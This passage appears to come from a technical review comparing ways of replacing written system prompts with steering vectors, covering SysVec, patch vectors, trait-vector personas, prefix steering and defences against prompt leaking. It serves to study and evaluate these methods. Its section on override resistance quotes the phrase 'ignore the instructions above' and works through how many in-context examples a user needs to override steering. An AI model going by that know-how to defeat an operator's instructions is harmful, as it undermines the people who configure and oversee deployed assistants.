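All five prompts open with the same paragraph of about 90 words, which explains what a GPT is and gives the assistant's name. This paragraph makes up about half of the Paimon prompt and rarely affects an answer, so the vector has less to encode than you would expect from the token counts. The rest of each prompt mostly describes the assistant's role and tone, except in the Stoic prompt, which has a long series of specific rules. Each reply must open with the philosopher's name, say "we Stoics" rather than "the Stoics", and stay gender-neutral unless the user's gender is known.

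GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions for each assistant, and Cao and colleagues used 800 for training and 200 for testing. GPT-4o also judged the answers. It was given the system prompt, the question and the answer, and it wrote a short explanation followed by a single mark from 1 to 10 for how well the answer followed the prompt and addressed the question. Cao and colleagues call this the Response Utility Score.

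### Scores against the prompt, LoRA and soft prompts

On Llama-3-8B, the system vector scored 7.32 and the written prompt 7.35. The table also shows how much of the written prompt's improvement over no prompt each method recovers.

| Method | Score | Share of the prompt's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 3.49 | 0% |
| LoRA, same training time as SysVec | 4.47 | 25% |
| LoRA, trained until it stopped improving | 5.84 | 61% |
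| Soft prompt, same training time as SysVec | 6.05 | 66% |
| Soft prompt, trained until it stopped improving | 6.41 | 76% |
| SysVec | 7.32 | 99% |
| Written prompt | 7.35 | 100% |

A weak replacement could score well below the text prompt on this test, unlike in the RoleLLM comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B. Cao and colleagues also report nearly equal scores for the vector and the text prompt on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. With the Paimon prompt on Llama-2-7B, the vector scored 7.80 and the text 7.76.

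The comparison with LoRA and soft prompts is less convincing than the comparison with the written prompt. SysVec was trained on both preferred and rejected answers, while the other two methods were trained only on preferred answers, with the standard supervised fine-tuning loss. Any difference in results could therefore come from the loss or from the type of replacement. Training a LoRA with the preference loss would have shown which of the two matters.

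Lack of capacity doesn't explain the lower scores either. The LoRA applied rank-8 updates to the query and value matrices, which on Llama-3-8B comes to about 3.4 million trained parameters, more than 800 times as many as the vector has. The soft prompt had as many positions as the written prompt has tokens, so it could have matched the written prompt perfectly by learning the embeddings of those tokens. Training from a random start didn't find that solution or an equally good one. Dong and colleagues came within two percentage points of the written prompt on Qwen3-4B with a single trained token, which also suggests that the soft prompt in this comparison was weaker than soft prompts can be.

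The system vector does take much less storage than the LoRA. At two bytes per number, the vector takes up about 8 kilobytes and the LoRA about 7 megabytes. Cao and colleagues point out that users created more than three million custom versions of ChatGPT within two months. Storing that many would take about 25 gigabytes as vectors and 20 terabytes as LoRAs. Storing the LoRAs would be inconvenient for a company that already runs ChatGPT, but hardly "unrealistic", as Cao and colleagues call it.

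### General knowledge, layer and coefficient

A vector could follow the prompt well and still damage the model's other abilities. Cao and colleagues checked for this by running MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects, with the written prompt, with the system vector and with neither. All three models were about as accurate with the vector as with the prompt, and slightly more accurate with neither. In a further comparison, a LoRA lost about 5% relative to the written prompt, and SysVec lost less than 1%.

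This is reasonable evidence that the vector does little harm to factual recall. However, the written prompt is a lenient baseline because it also lowers accuracy slightly. A multiple-choice test also involves little writing, so it wouldn't show whether the vector makes long answers repetitive or confused.

Cao and colleagues tested layers 12 to 18 and coefficients from 0.25 to 1.75 on Llama-3-8B. Scores stayed largely stable near the defaults, but a badly chosen layer lowered them significantly. The best settings for one prompt usually worked for the others, so an operator would probably have to search for settings only once per model.

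Changing the coefficient α didn't steadily strengthen or weaken the vector's effect, although it tends to with vectors made by subtraction. This is probably because training fits the vector for use at only one strength. An operator who wants a slightly less theatrical dungeon master can't count on getting one by lowering α, and may have to rewrite the prompt and train again.

### How much the near-tie proves

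GPT-4o both wrote the questions and marked the answers, but this doesn't obviously favour the vector. The same target model wrote all the answers, so any bias GPT-4o has towards its own style should affect the written prompt and the vector about equally. Overlap between the training and test questions is a greater risk. Both sets came from the same generator with the same instructions, and Cao and colleagues removed only duplicates. Two of the five sample questions they print for Paimon are about her "favorite way to celebrate" and her "favorite memory". With 1,000 questions of this kind, the training set probably contained questions very similar to many of the test questions.

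Cao and colleagues tested this partly on 200 new questions written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The vector scored lower than the written prompt on these questions, by 0.23 with Llama-2-7B, 0.08 with Llama-3-8B and 0.37 with Mistral-7B. The gaps are small, and Cao and colleagues expect that better or more varied training questions could close them. However, Claude worked from the same instructions as GPT-4o, so the new questions are probably more like the old ones than real users' messages would be.

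The difference of 0.03 between vector and prompt could also be due to chance. In another of their experiments, on Llama-2-7B, scores under the vector had a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the spread is similar on Llama-3-8B, an average over 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.05, and the true gap could be 0.1 in either direction. That still supports calling the two nearly equal on this measure.

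The more serious problem is that the average score can hide the complete loss of a rule. Suppose a rule in one prompt applies to only 5 of its 200 test questions, the vector breaks it every time, and the judge takes off 4 points for each failure. The average for that prompt falls by 0.1, and the average over all five prompts falls by 0.02, which is too little to notice. If the judge overlooks the failures, or if the vector is slightly stronger on tone, the score may not fall at all.

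The questions also give the vectors few chances to fail. None of the five sample questions for the statistics teacher asks for a practice problem, so the rule about hints never applies to them. The Stoic prompt gives separate instructions for the first reply and the next, but the main test uses single questions. Cao and colleagues also trained vectors for 20 more prompts on Llama-3-8B, but they report only leakage results for those, so the utility scores rest on five prompts.

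A vector that perfectly imitated the prompted model would also copy its mistakes. The dungeon master's prompt tells the model to draw on an uploaded PDF of the game's basic rules. Llama-3-8B's sample answer refers to a wealth of information on campaign settings in its "knowledge source", although nothing in the set-up suggests that the model had the file. The answer still became a preferred example. Heyman and Vandeputte discarded answers in which the prompt had failed, but Cao and colleagues describe no such filter for SysVec.

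These weaknesses help explain why the near-tie differs from Heyman and Vandeputte's poor results for constant vectors at one layer. Their format tests checked whether each answer obeyed a specific rule, while a general score for following a role depends mostly on manner. But trained constant vectors also fell short in their personality tests, so part of the difference may come from SysVec's preference loss, though neither group compared the two kinds of training directly.

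### What a stricter test would check

A stricter test would split the prompt into separate requirements and report how often the vector meets each one. It would do the same for the written prompt, because models of this size break written rules as well. Four kinds of content need different checks:

| Content | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | The Stoic prompt's limit of one question per reply | A script counts the questions in each reply |
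| Fact | A shop accepts returns for 45 days | Users ask about returns in many different ways |
| Tool definition | The name and inputs of a function that looks up an order | Software runs the model's calls and records errors |
| Conditional instruction | The statistics teacher's rule about hints | Paired questions differ only in whether the rule applies |

The five leaked prompts contain no tool definitions and hardly any facts that a model could not have learned elsewhere. Paimon's travels are part of a popular game, so the vector may only need to activate what the model already knows about her. A shop's 45-day return period, by contrast, is arbitrary. The vector can encode it only if some of the training questions bring it up and training makes the model more likely to answer 45 days than the 30 that many shops offer. The same applies to function names, where a single wrong character can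 make the call fail.

A constant vector can in principle carry conditional instructions, because later layers can combine it with the user's request. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes ReLU(request + vector − 1), where "request" is 1 when the user asks for a practice problem and 0 otherwise, and "vector" is 1 when the system vector is present and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 only when both are present, so adding the same vector at every token can trigger a behaviour only when the user asks for a practice problem. But because the model is frozen, it must already contain a suitable unit. A prompt with twenty conditional rules would need many such units, all responding to the same vector without interfering with each other.

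### A later test with 50 prompts

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested SysVec on a much broader set of prompts. They collected 50 task-oriented system prompts from public sources and wrote about 100 ordinary questions for each, roughly 5,000 in total. A language-model judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on the same Response Utility Score and on functional consistency, which compared the answer with what the model wrote under the unprotected prompt. The table gives utility first and consistency second.

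| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt with an added instruction not to reveal it | 7.29 / 6.61 | 7.64 / 7.32 | 6.64 / 7.13 |
| AREA | 6.53 / 6.31 | 7.13 / 6.87 | 6.27 / 6.59 |
| PromptObfuscation | 4.34 / 4.49 | 5.34 / 5.16 | not tested |
| SysVec | 3.98 / 5.03 | 4.36 / 5.58 | 4.13 / 5.12 |

Yang and colleagues' own method, AREA, keeps the written prompt and adds a short soft prompt after it. PromptObfuscation replaces the text with a soft prompt. PromptObfuscation and SysVec, which both remove the text, lose a lot of utility, and SysVec loses the most. SysVec's scores are far below the 7.32 that Cao and colleagues reported and not far above the 3.49 that they measured with no prompt. The second comparison is rough because the questions and prompts differ.

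Several simple explanations for the disagreement don't fit. The judge's scoring doesn't seem to have been much harsher, since the written prompt scored about as well on the Llama models as it had for Cao and colleagues. Newer model versions can't be the whole reason, because both groups used the same Llama-2-7B chat model, and SysVec had its lowest utility score on that model. Training on the Llama models also took about as long in both studies, just under half an hour per prompt.

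Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the method's reliance on examples. They argue that real system prompts encode complex behaviour that a limited set of training questions can't fully cover. This fits how SysVec learns, since a rule that never affects a training answer can't affect the vector. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and the choice of prompts, the training questions and how they rebuilt the method could each account for part of the drop. Yang and colleagues also have a rival method to promote, just as Cao and colleagues had their own, so a third group's replication would be more informative than either result.

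Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen and Llama models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, much larger than those in the original study, and SysVec's utility was still lower than AREA's.

Their results are broader than those of Cao and colleagues, but they are still general scores rather than pass rates for individual rules. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing rules with three working agents built on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first had a short persona prompt, the second had a much longer prompt full of rules, and the third had to look up information in an external knowledge base. PromptObfuscation preserved the persona agent's behaviour over several turns of conversation, but it substantially degraded the rule-heavy agent and couldn't reliably preserve the third agent's lookups.

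Heyman and Vandeputte's results showed the same pattern, but the evidence for SysVec is indirect. Yang and colleagues left SysVec out of the experiment because AgentScope, the software that ran the agents, cannot add a vector at an intermediate layer. They also had to convert the soft prompts into ordinary tokens for AgentScope, and the conversion itself may have reduced their fidelity.

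## Building a vector without training one for each prompt

SysVec needs a new half-hour training run every time an operator changes the system prompt, so a company that hosts thousands of assistants would want a quicker way to make each vector. Ardoin and colleagues train one small network for each language model and reuse it for every prompt. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds ready-made trait vectors together to form a persona. Zhu and Zhu subtract average hidden states in the usual way, but apply the vector only around the start of an answer.

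### Compressing an instruction into one placeholder

The method of Ardoin and colleagues runs the model twice. In the first pass, the model reads an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital", and the software copies every token's hidden state at a middle layer. A small network then looks at each state on its own and gives it a weight wᵢ. The patch vector is the weighted sum:

v = Σ wᵢhᵢ

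In the second pass, a single placeholder character replaces the instruction, and the user's message is just "Italy". At an early layer, the software overwrites the placeholder's hidden state with v. The layers above process v like any other token's state, so later tokens can attend to it, and the model should answer "Rome".

Suppose again that hidden states had three numbers, and that only three words of the instruction mattered. With invented figures, the sum would look like this:

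| Word | Hidden state | Weight | Weighted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| country | (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| return | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| capital | (3, 0, 1) | 2 | (6, 0, 2) |
| Patch vector | | | (7, 0.5, 2) |

The patch vector points mostly toward "capital". By the middle layers, attention has mixed information from "country" into the state for "capital", so the sum can capture how the words relate as well as which words occur.

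On Llama-3.1-8B, copying from layer 12 and overwriting at layer 2 worked best, perhaps because overwriting early leaves more layers to process the vector. The choice of placeholder character mattered little. To see what the network had learned, Ardoin and colleagues gave it 100 rewordings of a question about a company's industry. In 85% of them, the network gave the most weight to "industry", "field" or "sector". In another 10%, it gave the most weight to the final punctuation mark, where models tend to gather information about the whole sentence.

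Setting the weights by hand can also work, but the same weighting rule can fail on another version of the model. For the prompt "Give me the capital city of a country I name:", Ardoin and colleagues weighted each token by 0.1 times its position and added 6 for "capital", "city" and the last token, so "the" got 0.3 and "capital" got 6.4. With the resulting vector, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the right capital for 85.1% of the countries, but the chat version got about 5.9% right with the same rule.

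The learned network has about 11 million parameters and is trained while the language model stays frozen. Its training targets are the correct answers rather than the prompted model's outputs, which may be why the patch vector scored higher than the written prompt on the training items (89.23% versus 85.75%).

### Why the loss of under 2% does not carry over

The network learned from eight kinds of task: capitals, country codes, continents, dates of events, translation from English to French, creators of artworks, antonyms and currencies. The main test used the same eight tasks with new wordings and items. Three further tasks were entirely new: translation from French to English, chemical symbols and addition. The table gives exact-match accuracy (%) on Llama-3.1-8B. The masked prompt leaves the placeholder unchanged, and the transformer compressor is a more flexible network that takes all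 the hidden states together and outputs the patch vector directly.

| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 86.92 | 94.95 |
| Patch vector, weighted sum | 85.35 | 63.01 |
| Patch vector, transformer compressor | 70.63 | 43.89 |
| Masked prompt | 34.03 | 18.45 |

On familiar tasks, the weighted sum recovers 97% of what the prompt adds, but on new tasks it recovers only 58%. The model got 95% of the new tasks right with the prompt, so they weren't too hard for it. The small loss of 1.57 points therefore applies to new phrasings of instructions that the network already knows. An operator's system prompt would usually be a new task.

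The "exact match" scoring is also looser than its name implies. An answer counts as correct if the target appears anywhere in the lower-cased output, so a model that repeats "France" could get credit for the country code "FR". This may partly explain how the masked prompt gets a third of the familiar items right without any instruction. The loose scoring affects every row of the table, though, so the comparison between methods still has some value.

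ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a stricter test because every question is a different prompt. Ardoin and colleagues compressed the question into the patch vector and showed the model only the four answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted sum scored 93% on the training questions and 77% on the test questions, while the transformer compressor scored 87% and 48%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the vector clearly conveys a lot about questions the network has never seen. It may not have to convey every word, though. One question asks which object a magnet attracts, and the word "magnet" alone would be enough to choose the iron nail over the wooden spoon, the plastic cup and the glass bottle.

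None of these experiments tests a long system prompt, which would probably be harder to replace. When each rule has its own tokens, an attention head can read the relevant rule and ignore the others. If one placeholder holds all the rules, the head gets a single value from it and can only change how much weight it gives that value. Other heads and later layers may still separate the rules, but the model can no longer choose between them in the easiest way, by attending to some tokens and not others.

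The proof by Zhu and Zhu points to a related difficulty. For one attention head, their exact replacement for a prompt also contains a weighted sum of the prompt's hidden states:

r = Σⱼ (aⱼ / A)(hⱼ − h) + cz

Here h is the state of the token that receives the shift r, aⱼ is the attention weight of prompt token j, and A is the total weight of the prompt and the shifted token. The last term, cz, adjusts how well the shifted token matches the query without changing its value. The weights aⱼ change with the query, whereas Ardoin and colleagues' network must fix its weights before the user asks anything. This hardly matters for a single instruction, since "capital" should get a large weight whichever country the user asks about, but with twenty rules the best weights depend on the question. The comparison is only suggestive, because the formula describes one layer and the patch vector moves from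 one layer to another.

### How much one vector can hold

A single vector can encode more than one task. In a separate experiment, Ardoin and colleagues optimised one patch vector directly, much as SysVec does, instead of using the weighted sum. Users specified the task by number, as in "Task 3: Italy". Accuracy did not measurably fall as the number of tasks rose to nine, on either Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.2-1B.

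The vector acts as a numbered menu, and the user picks an item in their message. This is encouraging for prompts with conditional rules, because it shows that one fixed vector can produce different behaviour depending on what the user writes. However, the model could already do all nine tasks, so the vector only had to point to them, not store an arbitrary fact such as a shop's 45-day return period. Real users also don't number their requests. And because this vector needed its own training, the experiment shows what a vector can hold, but not whether a reusable network could find it.

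Smaller models did worse on the ARC-Easy test questions, which Ardoin and colleagues attribute to their shorter hidden states. They list hidden states of 1,024 numbers for Llama-3.2-1B (the released model has 2,048), 2,560 for Qwen3.5-4B, and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral3-8B. The four models also differ in depth and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of hidden-state size. The nine-task result on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, suggests that hidden-state size may not be the main limit, at least for short instructions.

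Ardoin and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, splitting a prompt into blocks and giving each block its own patch vector. A prompt with ten blocks would then take up ten tokens, and the model could again attend to some blocks more than others.

### Adding trait vectors together

A persona can also be assembled from parts. Feng and colleagues used the persona-vector pipeline to make ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Extraversion, for example, has an outgoing vector and a solitary one. The composite persona is a weighted sum of traits:

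v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

An operator who wants a warm, talkative assistant adds the outgoing and compassionate vectors, and can change the mixture later by changing two numbers.

How cleanly this works depends on the angles between the vectors. If two trait vectors have length 1 and an angle θ between them, the sum moves the hidden state along the first trait by

α₁ + α₂ cos θ

When two trait vectors are at a right angle, cos θ is zero and adding the second trait doesn't change the amount of the first. With a cosine of 0.5, each unit of the second trait would add half a unit of the first. Feng and colleagues describe their traits as approximately orthogonal, meaning close to right angles. This can be true only of traits from different dimensions, since the two ends of one dimension point in strongly opposed directions. Even then there are exceptions, such as nervous and careless, which have a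 positive cosine.

Subtracting an opposed vector can strengthen a trait. With a cosine of −0.8 between the outgoing and solitary vectors, subtracting solitary from outgoing would give 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 units of outgoingness, and the subtraction did raise extraversion more than the outgoing vector alone. Adding the compassionate vector to outgoing raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting it kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

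Feng and colleagues also measured interference directly by holding the outgoing coefficient at 1 and varying the compassionate one from −1 to 2. Each unit of change shifted agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points out of 100 and extraversion by 0.6. This ratio of nearly nine to one is reassuring, but it comes from one pair of traits, and nervous and careless would have been a harder test. Agreeableness also started at 91, so it had little room to rise.

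An operator who combines several traits may have to weaken each one, even if the traits are independent. Five perpendicular vectors of equal length, each with a coefficient of 1, add up to a vector √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long as any one of them. Heavy steering makes answers incoherent, so a persona with five strong traits may become incoherent at smaller coefficients than a persona with one.

Scaling a single trait works in most cases, though not evenly. These scores from 0 to 100, which GPT-4.1-mini assigned, show how strongly Qwen2.5-7B expressed each trait at four coefficients:

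| Vector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

A coefficient of 1 makes the model very careless but only moderately nervous, so an operator has to calibrate each trait separately. The dependable vector can add little because the model already scores near the maximum for that trait, and Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the self-interested vector to safety training. The effect also depends on the layer. The careless vector scores 84.4 at layer 20, compared with 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25.

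On a personality questionnaire adapted for language models, Feng and colleagues report a strongly linear relation between coefficient and score, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. A high correlation is weak evidence of linearity here, because the nervous scores in the table have a correlation of 0.95 with the coefficient even though more than half of the rise comes in the last step.

### Trait vectors against prompts and fine-tuning

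PersonalityBench, an outside benchmark with about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait, allows a comparison with other methods. GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 5 for each end of a dimension, and the two ratings are added, for a maximum of 10. The averages for LLaMA-3-8B are:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 9.61 |
| Trait vector | 9.60 |
| Prompt with a model-written description of the trait | 9.43 |
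| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 |
| Activation Addition | 8.20 |

The vectors match fine-tuning and beat the longer prompt, the better of the two, by only 0.17. The one-adjective prompt's low score may be a mistake. It includes a 7.18 for neuroticism, but the appendix lists 4.77 for that prompt at each end of the dimension, or 9.54 in total, which is the main table's figure for the longer prompt. The vectors' lead also depends on having a capable model write the contrasting prompts. When Qwen2.5-1B wrote them instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the vectors' score fell to 8.93, below the longer prompt's.

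PersonalityBench tests one trait at a time, so it doesn't measure composite personas. To test those, Feng and colleagues wrote 100 conversations with eight scenarios each. Before every reply, the model uses the user's message and a description of its character to predict a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each dimension. The software drops the small coefficients, adds up the remaining vectors and steers the reply. A judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73.2% of cases on Ministral-8B and 90.8% on Qwen3-4B, with the other models in between. Steered replies won only 48.0% to 61.4% of comparisons on depth and relevance. The comparison with an unsteered model shows that the composite has an effect, but not whether a written instruction to sound stressed would have worked as well.

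The system also keeps the written description that a vector is supposed to replace. In one scenario, an overworked food truck owner received an invitation to join a trade association. Steering made his reply sound harassed, but his job, his customers and the invitation still came from text. Similarly, adding vectors for outgoing, careless and inventive might produce a reckless talker, but it wouldn't produce a specific character such as Jack Sparrow.

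### Steering only the start of an answer

Constant steering applies the vector at every token, while Heyman and Vandeputte vary its strength by token. Prefix steering, which Zhu and Zhu published in October 2026, applies the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or there and at the first few tokens of the answer. The steered token helps determine the first word of the answer, and later tokens can attend to it much as they would to a written instruction. In one example, steering only that token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused a request for drug synthesis without further steering.

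The vector itself needs no gradient training. For safety, sentiment and politeness, Zhu and Zhu subtracted the average hidden state of 100 negative examples from that of 100 positive ones. For the two answer formats, they ran 50 mathematics problems with and without the written instruction and averaged the difference in hidden state at the last prompt token. An operator could apply the second method to any system prompt, but the instructions in these experiments were only a sentence long.

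Zhu and Zhu then used 50 further examples to choose a layer and a strength. They took the combination that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy. They measured accuracy on the mathematics problems for the format tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the other tasks. The strengths they tried were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of a hidden state. These steps are coarse, and a finer search could change how the methods rank.

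Across the four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models from the format tests, steering only the first one or five tokens often reduced accuracy less than steering every token, while keeping much of the control. On OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one but reduced accuracy somewhat more. Gradually reducing the steering strength, or adapting it to the model's state, sometimes gave more control than steering only the first few tokens, but didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy.

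Steering had mixed results against written prompts. Prompts worked well for positive sentiment and politeness, as they had for boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals of harmful requests. Zhu and Zhu plot these scores but don't tabulate them, so the size of each advantage is hard to determine. The prompts were also minimal, such as "Respond politely and respectfully" for politeness, and more carefully written ones might have closed some of the gaps.

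Steering fewer tokens generally means steering them harder. Zhu and Zhu calculate the strength β at which shifting one token j has about the same effect on an attention head as shifting a whole set of tokens by λ:

β = λ · Σ aᵢ / aⱼ

The sum is over the attention weights of the whole set. If those weights add up to 12 and the chosen token has a weight of 3, steering that token alone at a strength of 0.4 replaces steering the whole set at 0.1. The formula assumes that steering barely changes the attention weights. Zhu and Zhu tested it on OLMo 3 7B against steering 128 tokens, and the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of those they tried.

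Models can tolerate such strengths at a single token. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the largest steering factor that doesn't corrupt answers. On a Llama model, it was 80 when steering only the last prompt token and 3 when steering every token of the prompt and answer. On a Gemma model, the corresponding factors were 50 and 3. Steering every answer token but no prompt tokens also allowed factors of 80 and 50, so the number of steered tokens can't fully explain the difference. Steering the entire prompt may interfere with how the model processes the question.

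Two related methods also change what later tokens read. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors for a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, which changes the cached keys and values. This still requires training, but it takes 37 times less computation than steering the full sequence. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits the cached values directly by adding the difference between contrasting examples at the middle layers. On 15 coding tasks, this had about half the effect of written text, with scores of 1.93 to 2.47 compared with 3.67 to 3.80.

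Prefix steering will probably work less well in long conversations. Suppose the answer in the earlier calculation grows by 100 tokens, each with a weight of 1. The weights then add up to 112, and the single token would need a strength of 3.7 instead of 0.4 to match constant steering. A fixed shift at one token therefore weakens relative to constant steering as the text grows, much as a system prompt may lose influence when its share of attention shrinks. An operator could apply the vector again at the start of every reply, but Zhu and Zhu tested only single answers of at most 4,096 tokens, so how well this would work over many turns is unknown.

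## Resistance to users who try to override the instruction

An operator who makes an assistant talk like a pirate can expect some users to tell it to stop. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* cites the risk of such overrides as one reason to move the prompt out of the context, and aims for an instruction that user input cannot "manipulate or overwrite". But its experiments mainly measure prompt leakage, so most of the evidence on overrides comes from other work.

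### Why a vector might hold, and why it might not

A written rule affects the model through attention, so a user can weaken it by adding text that draws attention away from it. Constant steering applies the same shift to the activations at every token, however long the conversation gets.

A vector also puts no instruction in the context for the user to contradict, quote back or reinterpret, so a message like "ignore the instructions above" has no written prompt to refer to. If the software applies the vector to the user's tokens as well as the answer's, the model's upper layers also receive a shifted representation of that message.

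The case against the vector is that the operator controls only αv in the formula h' = h + αv, while the user's words help determine h. In the earlier three-number example, adding the pirate vector (3, −1, 0) to the state (0.5, 2, 4) gave "Aye" a score of 2.5 and "Yes" a score of 1. Suppose a request for plain English moves the state to (−2, 3, 4) before steering. Adding the same vector gives (1, 2, 4), so "Aye" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2. The vector still raises "Aye" by 5 points relative to "Yes", but the request has lowered it by 4.5, more than its earlier lead of 1.5.

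A coefficient that varies by token may give the user a second way to override the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR computes the coefficient from the hidden state, so text that changes the state can also change the coefficient. The detector from the earlier example applies no steering to any state whose second number is below 1. An objection could therefore switch off the steering as well as the behaviour, even if the user knows nothing about vectors.

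Written text still has some influence on a model steered by a vector. For example, Llama-3-8B with a system vector still follows an added written instruction to answer in French. The important question is how much user text it takes to override a vector of a given strength.

### Steering and user text on one scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the two forces into one equation. They treat the model as if it had a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I answer like a narcissist". The odds of the concept are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. In Bayesian reasoning, the log odds are a sum of two parts, one for the belief held beforehand and one for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the first part and that examples in the context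 change the second:

log odds = b + aα + γNᵖ

- b is the log odds with no steering and no examples.
- a is the change in log odds for each unit of the steering coefficient α.
- N is the number of examples in the context that show the concept.
- γ sets how much the examples count, and p is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, w·h, gives the log odds up to a constant, then adding αv to the hidden state changes that sum to w·h + α(w·v). The added term, α(w·v), is the same whatever the user has written.

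Suppose the concept is rudeness. The operator steers against it with a negative coefficient, while the user tries to override the steering by filling the context with examples of rude answers. The table gives the probability of a rude reply, using the invented values b = −3, a = 1.5, γ = 1 and p = 0.5.

| α | No examples | 16 examples | 64 examples | Examples needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
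| 0 | 5% | 73% | 99% | 9 |
| −1 | 1% | 38% | 97% | about 20 |
| −2 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 36 |

The last column comes from setting the log odds to zero and solving for N:

N* = (−(b + aα) / γ)^(1/p)

Steering at −2 doubles the barrier from 3 to 6 but quadruples the number of examples the user needs (N*), because later examples have less effect. N* is still finite for every coefficient, so a user with enough room in the context can eventually override the steering.

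Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on traits that chat models usually deny having: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each trait, they gave the model 1,000 statements and asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would say each one. The context held between 0 and 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered in line with the trait. They also added a difference-of-means vector at one layer, using 33 coefficients, some of which steered the model towards the trait and some away from it.

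On Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions for coefficients left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual behaviour at 0.98. Its predictions of the crossover point N* had correlations of 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B. When steered away from a trait, the model needed more examples before it adopted the trait. But with many examples, it answered in line with the trait almost every time, at any coefficient within the range where steering worked normally. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern but needed far fewer examples, which suggests that more capable models may be easier to override with examples.

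An operator can't keep raising the coefficient until N* exceeds the number of examples a user could supply, because the equation held only for coefficients between −3 and 3 on three of the traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond those ranges, the answers moved towards 50/50, even with many examples. On another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

The equation from Bigelow and colleagues suggests how a vector and a written persona prompt might differ, although they did not compare the two. A written instruction is part of the context, so it would count as evidence. Suppose it contributes −3 to the log odds of rudeness, as much as steering at −2. Both defences then hold until the user supplies 36 examples. If the user adds a command that makes the model discount the written instruction completely, its −3 disappears and 9 examples are enough to overcome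 it, while the vector's −3 remains. On this reading, commands can't cancel the vector, but it resists examples no better than a written instruction does. The experiments used only examples, so they did not test the prediction about commands.

### Training a vector to suppress a concept

Commands are the subject of one of the attack tests in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, the Stanford work on Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). The training data for each concept are 72 requests, each with one answer that includes the concept and one plain answer. Training then has two goals. Adding the vector should make the concept answer more likely than the plain one, and removing the vector's direction from the hidden state should do the reverse. With L(y) for the average log-probability per token of answer y, the loss is

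S(add) = k · L(concept answer) − L(plain answer), with αv added

S(remove) = k′ · L(plain answer) − L(concept answer), with the direction removed

loss = −log σ(S(add)) − log σ(S(remove))

The weight k is the log-probability of the plain answer minus that of the concept answer in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. If the plain answer has a log-probability of −40 and the concept answer −100, k is 60, so training strongly pushes up the probability of the unlikely concept answer. The weight k′ uses the opposite difference, which is −60 here, so it stays at 1.

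SysVec's loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one, which keeps the model close to its normal behaviour. The Stanford team left out this comparison because it makes it harder to get the model to, for example, mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. "Reference-free" is a slight exaggeration because the unsteered model is still used to set the weights in the loss. Training also draws the steering strength α at random from a set of positive values, whereas SysVec trains at one fixed strength.

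The removal step uses this formula:

h' = h − (ReLU(h·v) / ‖v‖²) v

The fraction measures how far the state already points along v, and the formula subtracts that much. A state that points away from v stays as it is. The steered pirate state from before, (3.5, 1, 4), has a dot product of 9.5 with v = (3, −1, 0), and ‖v‖² is 10, so the formula subtracts 0.95v and leaves (0.65, 1.95, 4). "Aye" drops from 2.5 to −1.3, while "Yes" rises from 1 to 1.95.

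Removal subtracts more of v when the user pushes harder. If a user's text pushed the state further, to (6.5, 0, 4), the formula would subtract 1.95v, giving the same (0.65, 1.95, 4). Subtracting v once would leave (3.5, 1, 4), and "Aye" would still be ahead. In the suppression tests, however, the Stanford team used a negative coefficient, which subtracts a fixed multiple of v however hard the user pushes. The results therefore come from the version that strong pressure can, in principle, overcome more easily.

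### Suppression under attack

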